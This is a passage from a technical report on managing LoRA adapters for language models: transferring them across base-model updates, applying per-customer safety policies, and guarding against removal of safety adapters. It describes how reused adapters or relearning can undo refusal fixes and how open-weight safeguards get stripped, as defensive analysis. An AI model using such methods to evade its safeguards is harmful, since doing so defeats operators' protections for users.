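The simplest alternative is to keep the old base running, which needs no training data and leaves the adapters' behavior unchanged. One extra copy of the base can serve all 2,000 adapters, so the extra memory is modest for a large provider. Costs grow if customers stay on several old versions, since each version needs its own servers and security work. These customers also miss the new base's improvements. None of the transfer studies discussed here measures the long-term cost of this option.

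Retraining an adapter on the new base gives customers the new base's improvements. Both retraining and ReLoRA's second step require the original training data, which the operator may no longer have.

#### Transferring an adapter without data

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, try to convert the adapter using only its own weights and those of the two bases. For each matrix, their method finds the 320 strongest input and output directions in the old base and maps them as closely as possible onto those of the new one. It then keeps the part of the adapter's update that lies along the mapped directions:

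ΔW_new = Ũ(ŨᵀΔWṼ)Ṽᵀ

Ũ and Ṽ contain the mapped output and input directions. The conversion took about six minutes and 5.5 gigabytes of memory on an NVIDIA V100, an older GPU.

Xia and colleagues tested four models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights on four question-answering tests. They report that converted adapters improved accuracy by an average of 0.848% relative to the base, close to the 0.976% from adapters trained directly on the new model. However, the 16 results they list for each kind average 0.67% for converted adapters and 1.32% for trained ones.

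Neither average is strong evidence that the transfer worked. In 12 of the 16 cases, the converted adapter changed accuracy by 0.3% or less, as would be expected if it did almost nothing. The trained adapters often had little effect either, so there was not much to transfer. This uncertainty would be dangerous with a safety adapter, because ordinary test scores would look normal even if the conversion had removed the adapter's effect.

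*LORA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the adapter during its original training so that it will be easier to convert later. The paper tests this method mainly on image generators. The method can't help an operator whose existing adapters were trained without the restriction.

#### Learning from the old model

Heirloom, the system that Chen and colleagues built for phones, transfers the old model's behavior instead of its weights. The phone runs the old base and adapter on stored inputs, such as film descriptions, and records the probability they give to each possible tag. It then unloads the old base and trains an adapter for the new one to reproduce those probabilities. This works even if the two models have different layers and vocabularies, and it doesn't require the tags the user originally chose. However, the old base must remain available until the phone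 has recorded these probabilities.

The table shows average accuracy for 19 users. The general adapter had learned the task from other people's tags, and both Heirloom and retraining started from it.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base with personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New base with general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
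| New base with Heirloom | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| New base, retrained on the user's tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Heirloom preserved average accuracy, but the new model wrongly answered 13% to 15% of the questions the old model had answered correctly. With retraining, the figure was 15% to 21%. An operator who compared only the averages would miss these errors, so a test after a base update should also compare individual answers.

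Heirloom's main advantage over retraining is that it doesn't need the user's past choices. But moving one adapter to Qwen3.5-4B on a phone took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery, while retraining took about 10 minutes and 5%. Retraining also did better at writing headlines in a user's style for nine of the ten users in each of two upgrades.

Chen and colleagues also tried LoRASuite, another method that converts an adapter's weights. On the Phi upgrade, the new base scored 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter. LoRASuite's released code didn't support these models, so they wrote their own version from the published equations, and the failure may partly reflect that implementation.

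#### Safety after a transfer

None of the main experiments in these four papers measures whether refusals or other safety behaviors survive a transfer. ReLoRA's tests use classification and multiple-choice questions, Cross-LoRA's use question answering, LoRA-X's mostly assess images, and Heirloom's cover film tags, product ratings and headlines. Xu and colleagues expect their method to work when a provider updates a base model through alignment training, which includes teaching it to refuse, but they tested it only on updates from further pretraining.

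### Apple's version-locked adapters

Apple has deployed version locking, which allows an adapter to run only on the base model version it was made for. In the 26 series of its operating systems, developers could train adapters for Apple's on-device language model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit matched a particular range of system versions, and developers had to train an adapter for every toolkit version they wanted to support. Apple also told them to evaluate each adapter on each model version and to test it for safety.

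Developers could not choose to stay on an old base model. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* explains that the model changes when a person updates the device, so an app may have users on several versions at once. Apple lists three versions, for systems 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. Each adapter took about 160 megabytes, and Apple advised developers to keep the adapters on a server and let each device download the one that matched its model version.

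Apple has since dropped support for adapters, starting with version 27, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum. The reply gives no reason, but Apple had already warned developers about the "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)". Developers can still write prompts for Apple's model or use a different model through the same software. If they ship their own base model, they can decide when to update it.

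Apple advises developers to test their prompts on each new model as well, and to maintain a different prompt for each version if necessary. But a developer can rewrite a prompt without training data or GPUs, and the same text will at least run on every version.

### When the new base contains a safety fix

Suppose a provider discovers a jailbreak and trains the base model to refuse it. Customers whose adapters run on the old base remain exposed until they move to the new one. If they move quickly by reusing their old adapters, those adapters may undo the fix.

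In the earlier example, the model refuses when its score is above zero. The fix raises the score for the jailbreak by 2, from −1 to 1. An old adapter for classifying film reviews happens to lower it by 0.8, to 0.2, so the model still refuses. But ReLoRA may strengthen the adapter to recover its accuracy. For one set of film reviews, its search produced α = 0.1 and β = 1.7. With these values, if the effects simply add, the score becomes 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 1.7 × 0.8 = −0.16, and the model answers the jailbreak. Further training might change this result, but neither the search nor the training objective rewards refusals.

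Heirloom could bring back the fault in another way. Chen and colleagues found that it tends to preserve the old model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If the stored prompts included the jailbreak, the new adapter would learn to imitate the unsafe answer the fix was meant to prevent. The operator could leave out every prompt the new base refuses, or add examples of correct refusals, but would still have to test whether this worked.

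Training a new adapter on the fixed base doesn't copy the old model's answers, but *You Snooze, You Lose* found high attack success rates after specialized training without safety examples. The operator should therefore include such examples and test the jailbreak again. With 2,000 adapters and 100 GPUs, the last customers would wait more than three days for retraining alone.

In the meantime, the operator could put a guardrail model in front of both bases to block the jailbreak. The guardrail doesn't depend on the base model's weights, so the same one can protect customers before and after they move. The operator could then move the most exposed adapters first. If the guardrail misses too many attacks and the possible harm is severe, the operator may do better to switch customers to the new base immediately, even though they would lose their customization until their adapters are ready.

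Customers with full fine-tunes would face the same choice, but with more weights to retrain and test. Those who had customized the model only through a system prompt would get the fix without retraining, as soon as the provider replaced the base. They would still need to check that their prompt didn't weaken the fix.

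## Giving each customer a different policy

Suppose a company runs one base model for two customers, a hospital and a children's tutoring service. When a nurse asks what dose of paracetamol is toxic, the hospital wants a precise answer. If a child asks the tutor the same question, the tutoring service wants the model to leave out the number and suggest talking to an adult. The right answer depends on who is asking, so the company can't choose a policy from the text of the question alone.

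### From the customer's identity to an answer

If each customer has its own adapter, a request goes through four steps:

1. The customer's application sends the request with an access key, and the server checks which customer the key belongs to.
2. The server looks up that customer's record, which lists the approved adapter version, base version and strength.
3. The server runs the base model with that adapter.
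4. The server returns the answer and logs the customer and the adapter version.

A wrong entry in step 2 applies the wrong policy without causing an error, because the hospital's adapter also runs on the tutor's requests. A nurse who gets the tutor's policy will notice the missing number and complain. The opposite mix-up is more serious because a child is told the toxic dose and probably nobody reports it. If the adapter is missing, rejecting the request is safer than falling back to the base model with no customer policy, as some servers might.

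The server also shouldn't infer a user's role from the conversation, since a child can type "I am a nurse". If the hospital serves both staff and patients, its application has to send the user's role separately, and the operator has to trust the hospital's login system.

A lookup returns the same result every time, so the operator can check each record by sending one question with a known answer. A classifier that predicts from the text when to apply a policy will make some mistakes even if every record is correct. Two of the three designs below use such a classifier.

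### Apple's adjustable safety adapters

The Disentangled Safety Adapters that Krishna and colleagues built at Apple let an operator change the strength of a safety module without retraining it. The module reads the base model's activations and calculates its own logits for the next token. The system then mixes the two sets of logits:

p = softmax[λ z_base + (1 − λ) z_adapter]

Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the base model alone determines the token, and at λ = 0 the module does. Suppose the answer to a harmful request can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". If the base model gives these words logits of 4 and 2, and the module gives them 1 and 5, the probability of "Sorry" is 12% at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 0.

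Using the module on every request made ordinary answers worse. At its best setting, λ = 0.4, a small version called LST+ kept 91% of the base model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. But it reduced the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests, as measured by StrongREJECT, by only 45%. Krishna and colleagues therefore added a classifier that also reads the base model's activations. The system sets λ to 1 for requests the classifier labels safe, so the base model answers alone, and to a lower value (0 in the main test) for requests it labels unsafe.

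The researchers chose Zephyr-7B as the base model because it had no explicit safety training. The table compares Zephyr-7B with an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same safety data and with two versions of the new design. The second version, LLD, copies the base model's last two layers and adjusts the copies.

| System | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) | MT-Bench | MMLU |
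|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 15% | 7.07 | 51.2% |
| LoRA adapter | 0.04 | 66% | 6.37 | 46.0% |
| LST+ with classifier | 0.04 | 74% | 6.89 | 48.7% |
| LLD with classifier | 0.11 | 55% | 7.07 | 50.2% |

LST+ with the classifier improved the StrongREJECT score by 93%, the same as LoRA. The researchers report that it kept 98% of MT-Bench performance, compared with 90% for LoRA, and increased computation by less than 2%. LLD preserved more of the base model's abilities but was less safe, and it increased computation by as much as 8%.

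The 93% may partly reflect poor answers rather than good refusals. StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that this made an earlier version of the module look safer than it was. LST+'s answers also got worse as λ fell, and at λ = 0 LST+ answers every flagged request without using the base model's logits.

The base model answers alone whenever the classifier labels a question safe, so the 2.5-point loss on MMLU must come from questions labeled unsafe. The classifier must therefore have raised false alarms on at least 2.5% of these ordinary exam questions. A hospital might see more false alarms, because many routine medical questions mention poisons, overdoses or self-harm.

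Krishna and colleagues tested one safety policy rather than a separate one for each customer. An operator could choose λ = 0 for the tutor and λ = 0.6 for the hospital, but λ changes the policy's strength on every subject at once, so it can't allow questions about toxic doses while fully blocking questions about weapons. That would require separate classifiers or modules for different subjects, and the researchers never combined more than one classifier and one safety module. Raising λ also can't make the system more permissive than the base model, because λ = 1 restores the base model.

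### Generating an adapter for any set of policies

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, give the operator control over individual subjects. Their system has eight written policies, on subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation, and the operator can switch on any subset. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. Instead of storing an adapter for each, the system uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network:

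1. A fixed model converts the text of each policy into a list of numbers.
2. An attention layer combines the lists and ignores those of policies the operator has switched off.
3. A small network turns the result into the matrices A and B of a LoRA adapter, which every layer of the base model shares.
4. The server adds this adapter to the base model.

The researchers created the training data by having the base model answer harmful prompts first with the policies included in the prompt, then without the relevant one. The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that imitate each kind of answer without the policy text in the prompt.

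The base models were two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows what share of their answers to harmful prompts a guardrail model classified as safe when all the policies were on.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | Average tokens per request, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8% | 80.0% | not given |
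| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 2,082 |
| Separately trained model | 84.5% | 97.0% | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% | 577 |

The results for policies in the prompt may contain a copying error, because both percentages are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a version of Compliance2LoRA with partial training data and the relevant policy switched off. The difference in tokens may also overstate the extra computation a written policy requires, because much of the difference is probably the policy text, whose activations a server can cache.

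To give customers different policies, the operator also has to be able to switch a policy off. Doing so usually made the model reason less about that policy, and its safety rate on the subject often fell, as intended. But for some subjects, including violence and sexual content, the model still gave safe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the base model, which had already learned to refuse those requests. Switching a policy off changes only the generated adapter, so refusals stored in the base model's fixed weights remain.

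The base model may not be the only source of these refusals. In a version of Compliance2LoRA without the DPO stage, the 7B model gave safe answers 90.9% of the time even with the relevant policy switched off, compared with 80.0% for the base model alone. The generated adapter may have made the model more cautious in general, or the policies still switched on may have covered some of the same requests.

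If a hospital wants frank answers about sexual health, switching off the policy on sexual content may not be enough. The operator might also need an adapter trained on good answers to questions the base model refuses, and would have to check that the adapter did not weaken other refusals.

Switching policies off also affected policies that were still on. The researchers counted the answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned each policy. When they switched off the privacy and sexual content policies on the 7B model, mentions of the misinformation policy rose from 266 to 359. On the 1.5B model, they fell from 173 to 138. When the policies were written in the prompt instead, removing the same two had a similar side effect, reducing the 7B model's mentions of the misinformation policy from 226 to 143.

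These counts measure reasoning, not refusals, so customers might not notice the changes. They also cover only the three possible pairs of three policies. An operator should therefore test each set of policies it sells, as it would any combination of adapters.

### Correcting harmful answers after the model writes them

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the base model writes its answer first. One adapter, the router, then checks the answer for six kinds of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behavior, violence and a general category. If the router finds one, it selects a second adapter, the corrector for that harm, which rewrites the answer. A customer's policy could be a list of correctors. The tutor might use all six, while the hospital might leave out the one for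 sexual content because it could rewrite answers about anatomy.

Ordinary LoRA adapters would make this slow. They change the activations for every token, so the router and then the corrector would each have to process the whole conversation again. The system instead uses activated LoRA, which Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) present in *Activated LoRA*. The server inserts a short fixed text, the invocation sequence, and the adapter changes only the tokens that follow it:

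- before the invocation sequence, W = W₀
- after it, W = W₀ + ΔW

The base model's stored activations for the earlier text are still valid, so the adapter can reuse them. During training, the adapter learns to work with this mixture of activations from two sets of weights. Greenewald and colleagues report that activated LoRA was 10 to 20 times faster than ordinary LoRA and about as accurate. In Campbell and colleagues' tests, the wait for the first token increased as a conversation grew with ordinary LoRA but stayed constant with activated LoRA. The user still has to wait for the whole first answer before a correction can begin.

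Campbell and colleagues trained the system on two IBM models, the 2-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Granite 3.3, and tested it on three collections of harmful answers. The router's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was above 80% on all three. Another IBM model supplied the correct labels, so the score measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

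For corrections, an AI judge compared each new answer with the harmful original. The table shows how often the judge preferred the new answer on one dataset, BeaverTails, with the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Harm | Granite with a written instruction, no adapter | Corrector without the router | Router chooses the corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| Profanity | 91% | 93% | 71% |
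| Sexual content | 86% | 81% | 49% |
| Social bias | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| Unethical behavior | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Violence | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The last two columns use the same correctors, so most of the difference probably comes from the router choosing the wrong corrector or none. The loss was smaller on a second collection, SafeRLHF, and almost disappeared on the third, HarmfulQA. The loss from routing mistakes therefore varies a lot with the kind of answers the system has to sort.

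The correctors may not need to be adapters. In the first column, Granite did about as well when the researchers instructed it to remove the harm. An operator could add such an instruction after the answer, which would also let the model reuse its stored activations. The operator could then edit the instruction without training anything.

The system can correct only one kind of harm per answer. Suppose the hospital has switched off the corrector for sexual content, and an answer contains both a description of sexual anatomy and a slur. If the router picks sexual content, no corrector runs and the slur stays. The operator also needs access to the base model's weights and has to retrain the router whenever it adds or removes a corrector.

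### Writing the policy in the system prompt

A system prompt can hold the customer's policy in ordinary language. The hospital's staff can read it, and an edit takes effect with the next request. But the model may not follow the policy, especially when several rules apply at once.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, measured this with 30 simulated companies, each with about 29 rules in the system prompt. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch product. One rule allows product descriptions and another forbids personal medical advice, so the chatbot should describe the product without saying whether this customer should eat it.

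The researchers tested five models on these combined requests and on simpler ones that involved one rule each. The models made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of the single-rule requests and 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined ones. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate on combined requests. In a typical failure, a model gave restricted information before completing a required check. Longer requests were not noticeably harder than shorter ones, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

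The researchers designed the requests to expose errors, so these rates don't predict how often a real chatbot will fail. When a model wrote test requests from the policies without their method, the error rate was only 4.0%. But the AI judge missed about 30% of the errors people found, so the true rates on these requests may be higher.

The problem appears to occur in deployed chatbots. In a sample of 1,000 human-labeled conversations, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and these were about three times as likely as the others to contain an error. Liu and colleagues also sent 30 combined requests to each of three city government chatbots, and 44 of the 90 answers were wrong.

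This does not show that adapters would do better, because Liu and colleagues did not test any. The safety rates for Compliance2LoRA also don't show whether the model can give the allowed part of an answer while withholding the rest.

### Guardrail models that read the policy

Older guardrail models learn a fixed list of forbidden categories. A newer kind reads the customer's rules along with the conversation, so it needs no retraining when the rules change, as *LPG* (2026) points out. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement in which each request lists the categories to block and sets a sensitivity between 0 and 1. Like λ, the sensitivity setting controls strength, but the operator can also turn individual categories off.

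*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply written rules by asking them to identify every rule that a conversation violated. GPT-5.5 found the exact set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a model built for reading policies, the figures were 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

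Checking one rule at a time, with the related rules supplied, raised that model's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. But those policies had 29 rules on average, so a full check could require 29 runs of the guardrail.

The test is stricter than a guardrail's usual job. Conversations violated about six rules on average, and a guardrail that finds five of six fails the test but would still block the answer. The low scores are more worrying if the hospital needs to know exactly why the guardrail blocked an answer.

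Models do better when they only have to decide whether a policy has been violated. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that their 4-billion-weight guardrail was right 89.3% of the time on their own test, which used policies of up to 100 rules. It was right 71.8% of the time on DynaBench, a test from another group. Operators should therefore test a guardrail on their own customers' policies instead of relying on the developer's figure.

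Deployed guardrails can get better results. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that one in production wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of requests and wrongly allowed fewer than 2%. These are the developers' own figures, and they cover the narrower task of stopping openly malicious users and requests outside an agent's purpose.

Reading a policy takes time. *LPG* found that guardrails that reason step by step were more than ten times slower than those that don't. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 240 milliseconds for a guardrail that selects the policy for the caller's situation and then judges the text. The selection step can also pick the wrong policy, so using a guardrail instead of adapters does not remove the risk of a routing mistake.

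Krishna and colleagues' classifiers reuse the base model's activations, so they added less than 1% to its computation, compared with 100% for a separate guardrail as large as the base model. Their best classifier using Qwen2.5-7B's activations detected unsafe answers in the BeaverTails collection with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the full-size guardrail. But the classifier learned its categories during training, so a customer can't change them by editing a written policy.

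### When each is easier to inspect or change

Suppose the hospital decides to let its pharmacists, but not its patients, ask about maximum opioid doses. If the policy is in a system prompt, someone can add a sentence to it, and a compliance officer can compare the new version with the old one. The operator still has to test the new rule with requests that involve other rules, since a rule that works alone may fail in combination.

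A policy-reading guardrail is just as easy to edit. *Persona Guardrail* treats each new version as a configuration change that colleagues review before release. A guardrail is also easier to inspect after the fact, because it gives a separate decision on each request, and some guardrails also report which rule they applied. But changing a guardrail can only unblock answers that the base model already gives, so it won't help if the base model refuses to give opioid doses.

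Changing an adapter usually means collecting examples, training and testing, and nobody can read the new rule in the resulting file. The three designs also have settings that an operator can change as quickly as a prompt, by adjusting λ, switching off a policy or removing a corrector from a customer's list. These settings allow only the kinds of changes the designers planned for. An operator can't use them to treat pharmacists differently from patients on a single class of drugs.

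An adapter is the better choice when the base model keeps refusing despite a clear instruction, or when the customer can show what it wants more easily than describe it. The tutoring service might have thousands of good explanations for seven-year-olds but no set of rules that would produce them. An adapter is also better for long policies, particularly with a small model that has trouble following them.

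Many operators will want to use an adapter, a prompt and a guardrail together, so the server has to select all three from the same customer record. If the hospital's adapter runs with the tutor's guardrail, the system will block dosing information that nurses need. If the tutor's requests reach the hospital's adapter and guardrail, only the tutor's prompt is left to stop the system from telling the child the toxic dose.

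## Protecting safety behavior when modules can be removed

An operator may load the wrong adapter by accident, but someone may also leave out a safety adapter on purpose. Whether they can depends mainly on who holds the weights. People who have downloaded the model can choose which adapters to load, while people who use it through a provider's website cannot.

### Who can run the base model alone

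The table compares four places where the weights may be.

| Location of the weights | Who could run the base without its safety adapter | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Staff who control the servers, or an intruder | Restrict access, check what each server loads, and fix faults centrally |
| Customer's own servers | The customer's administrators | Forbid it by contract, or encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved systems |
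| User's device | Someone who gets past the device's protections | Rely on the device's security and send updates |
| Public download | Anyone | Almost nothing once people have copies |

On a provider's servers, a missing safety adapter is more likely to result from a fault than from an attack. The file may fail to load, and the server may keep running without it. Theft is rarer but more serious, because an intruder who copies the base model and the safety adapter as separate files can immediately run the base model without the adapter.

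A customer may have an innocent reason to remove a safety adapter. Suppose a hospital runs the model in its own data center to keep patient records private, and the adapter blocks nurses' questions about overdoses. An engineer who deletes the adapter from the configuration file fixes that problem, but also removes its protection on every other subject. The developer may never find out, because the hospital's requests don't pass through the developer's servers.

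A phone maker can encrypt the model and allow only approved system software to run, which stops most owners from removing an adapter. But an attacker can study their own phone for as long as they like. If one person extracts the base model and publishes it, anyone can use it without the adapter.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can reliably withdraw an open-weight model after its release. OpenAI could return ChatGPT to an earlier version when a GPT-4o update went wrong, but it can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

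Many companies build on a public base model. An attacker who wants that model without a company's safety adapter can download it from the original source. Full fine-tuning would not prevent this either.

### What signatures, load checks and attestation can prevent

A digital signature lets a server confirm that an adapter file came from the developer and has not changed since. The developer calculates a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. The server recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the developer signs one list naming the base model, the safety adapter and its strength, the server can also detect a wrong combination.

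A signature shows who approved a file, not whether the file is safe. An old adapter with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the server also needs a record of the oldest version it may load. The base model has a valid signature too, so checking each file's signature will not stop a server from running the base model alone.

To prevent that, the server can refuse to start unless the safety adapter is present. A missing file then causes an outage instead of unprotected answers. Checking only that the file exists is not enough, because an adapter that is nearly empty or set to zero strength would pass while doing little or nothing. In Apple's Disentangled Safety Adapters, for example, setting λ to 1 leaves the base model to answer alone even though the adapter is loaded. The operator can catch these cases by sending the server a few harmful requests that the model is known to refuse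 when the adapter is working, at startup and at regular intervals.

These checks work well against accidents on a provider's servers. On a customer's servers, an administrator can edit the software and remove them.

Remote attestation is meant to address that weakness. A security chip in the customer's computer hashes the software as it loads and signs a report of the hash with a key the customer can't read. The developer supplies encrypted weights and releases the decryption key only if the report matches approved software. If an administrator removes the load check, the hash changes and the developer withholds the key.

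Attestation can therefore stop a customer from running the base model without the safety adapter, but only if neither the chip nor the approved software has a flaw that the customer can exploit. The developer also has to approve every software update, or the customer's model will stop working. The attestation report only identifies the software that started, so it cannot show whether the adapter refuses the right requests. Attestation cannot protect a model released for public download, because anyone can run the unencrypted weights on a computer that doesn't use attestation.

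None of these measures is specific to adapters. A provider would also want to stop a customer from replacing a fully fine-tuned model with another version. With a separate safety adapter, the server also has to check that the adapter is present and applied at the right strength.

### The Stable Diffusion safety filter

In 2022, Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, a safety classifier was "included by default in the overall software package" to remove images that the user might not want. The company said users could readily adjust the classifier's settings, and ActuIA reported that they could also disable it.

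The classifier was a guardrail model, not an adapter, but users could remove it in the same way. It could therefore help only people who wanted to avoid offensive images, because anyone who wanted to make them could take it out.

For version 2, the company built the protection into the model itself by removing nude images from the training data. The Decoder reported that when users protested, Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, replied that they could fine-tune the model with such content. By his account, users could still undo the protection, though doing so would now take a training run instead of a change of settings.

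### Built-in safety training can also be undone

Safety training inside the weights doesn't reliably survive a public release either. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make removing them more work.

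Removing safety behavior from an open-weight model does not currently seem to take much work. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says it takes little expertise or money. In a 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that others had modified to stop them refusing requests.

Once one person has removed the safety behavior from a public model and shared the result, anyone can download the modified version, whether the behavior was in an adapter or spread through all the weights. Putting safety behavior in a removable adapter therefore adds little to the risk from people willing to look for a modified version. It does remove the delay between the model's release and the first modified copy, which could matter if defenders need that time to prepare.

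Removing an adapter also restores the base model's abilities exactly, whereas fine-tuning might damage them. This advantage is probably small, because when Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on unsafe examples, refusals collapsed but scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

A removable safety adapter adds the most risk when the model runs on a customer's own servers. The hospital's engineer would probably not collect data and run a training job to weaken a model's refusals, but might well delete the line in a configuration file that loads the adapter. A fully fine-tuned model also has no separate safety file that could fail to load, although later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken its refusals by accident. On a provider's servers, a removable adapter gives ordinary users no new way to misuse the model, and checking that the adapter has loaded can deal with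 most accidents.

The harm from removing an adapter also depends on how safe the base model is. Removing all of Mou and colleagues' safety patches from Qwen2.5-7B, for example, would return its attack success rate to 40.05%. If the base model had no safety training, removing the module would leave almost no refusals.

A developer that publishes its weights can reduce this risk by training the base model to refuse the most dangerous requests and using adapters only for finer adjustments. It can also merge the safety adapter into the base model and publish only the merged weights. Removing the safety behavior would then take further training, as it would for a fully fine-tuned model, unless the original base model or the adapter is available elsewhere.

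Both options make customer policies less flexible, because refusals in the base model can persist when the operator switches a policy off. But those refusals also remain if someone deletes the safety adapter.

### Putting the dangerous capability in the removable part

Alternatively, the developer can put a dangerous capability, such as advanced knowledge of viruses, in a removable module and leave it out of the rest of the model. Removing the module then reduces the model's knowledge of viruses but doesn't change which requests it refuses. The developer can load the module only for vetted laboratories, or publish the model without it.

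*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to do this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. AE Studio, a technology company, carried out the work in collaboration with Anthropic. The paper concerns dual-use knowledge, which people can use for good or harm. Knowledge of virology, for example, can help someone develop a vaccine or a biological weapon.

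The most reliable way to give users different knowledge is to train a separate model for each capability profile (the set of abilities switched on for a given user or deployment), leaving the unwanted subjects out of its training data. This is called data filtering. Each filtered model has to learn a removed subject from scratch, so an attacker can't simply bring back hidden knowledge. But five profiles require five full training runs. GRAM tries to get similar results from one run:

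1. Before pretraining, the developer adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every MLP layer, a part of the Transformer that processes each token separately.
2. The developer labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one of the subjects.
3. On general text, the model updates its general weights. In some of these batches it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that its general abilities work with or without the modules.
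4. On text about a dual-use subject, the model makes predictions with the general weights and the matching module together. It always updates that module but updates the general weights only some of the time.
5. At inference, when the model is in use, the operator keeps the modules that the user may have and removes the others.

For an input h, each of these layers outputs:

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

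E₁ is the general part of the layer, and each other E is a module. The operator sets each module's m to 1 to keep the module or 0 to remove it.

GRAM's modules are not quite adapters as defined here, because the general weights are still changing while the modules are being trained. An operator can't add GRAM to a finished model such as Llama, so only the developer that pretrains the base model can choose to use it.

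#### How often the general weights learn from dual-use text

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest form of the method, which freezes the general weights whenever the model learns from dual-use text. In the main experiments, the general weights were frozen only part of the time, and on realistic data they still learned from about half of the dual-use batches.

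Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off in this setting with what they call the compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data, then find what fraction of that training it needed to reach the same loss, or prediction error, as the model being tested. A ratio of 0.6 means that the tested model predicts as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

A small test on children's stories compared never updating the general weights on the special topics with always updating them. Always updating them raised the ratio on removed topics, where lower is better, from 0.69 to 0.89, and the ratio on general stories, where higher is better, from 0.90 to 0.97. The general weights became better at prediction but also learned more about the topics the developer wanted to be able to remove.

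### Tests against separately filtered models

The story experiment used about 2 million synthetic stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues used a model with 26 million weights and a separate module for each of four topics, including encounters with aliens. They compared GRAM with separately filtered models, with LoRA adapters trained on a filtered base, and with MaxEnt, a method meant to remove knowledge from an already trained model. They then simulated an attacker by fine-tuning each model on a small sample of the removed topics. The table shows the average compute ratios.

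| Method | General stories (higher is better) | Topics kept (higher is better) | Topics removed (lower is better) | Removed topics after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's ratio of 0.77 on alien stories is a good result because it is close to that of the filtered models, which never saw an alien story in training. Those models could still score about the same because most of the words in such a story are ordinary, so the ratio doesn't mean that GRAM kept 77% of its knowledge of aliens. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics may partly reflect a weaker model overall, since it was also worse at general stories.

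In one example, the models continued a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

#### Realistic data and relearning

A larger experiment used 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. It also used about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The model had 800 million weights, and each module had 49.2 million.

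GRAM again came close to separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. It used no more computation than one ordinary training run, while filtering used five times as much. LoRA on a filtered base did about as well as GRAM.

To test whether the models could relearn removed subjects, the researchers fine-tuned them on 512 sequences from each subject, about half a million tokens or 1.3% of the subject's original training data. They allowed up to 200 passes over the sample and kept the best result. The GRAM and LoRA models resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models. The MaxEnt models recovered most of the knowledge they had appeared to lose, which suggests that MaxEnt had suppressed it without removing it.

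This test represents an attacker with very little data. Roland and colleagues expect that much more data or computation would restore part of a removed capability, even in a filtered model. Virology papers are easy to find, so a determined attacker with public weights might have far more than 512 sequences.

#### Results from 50 million to 5 billion weights

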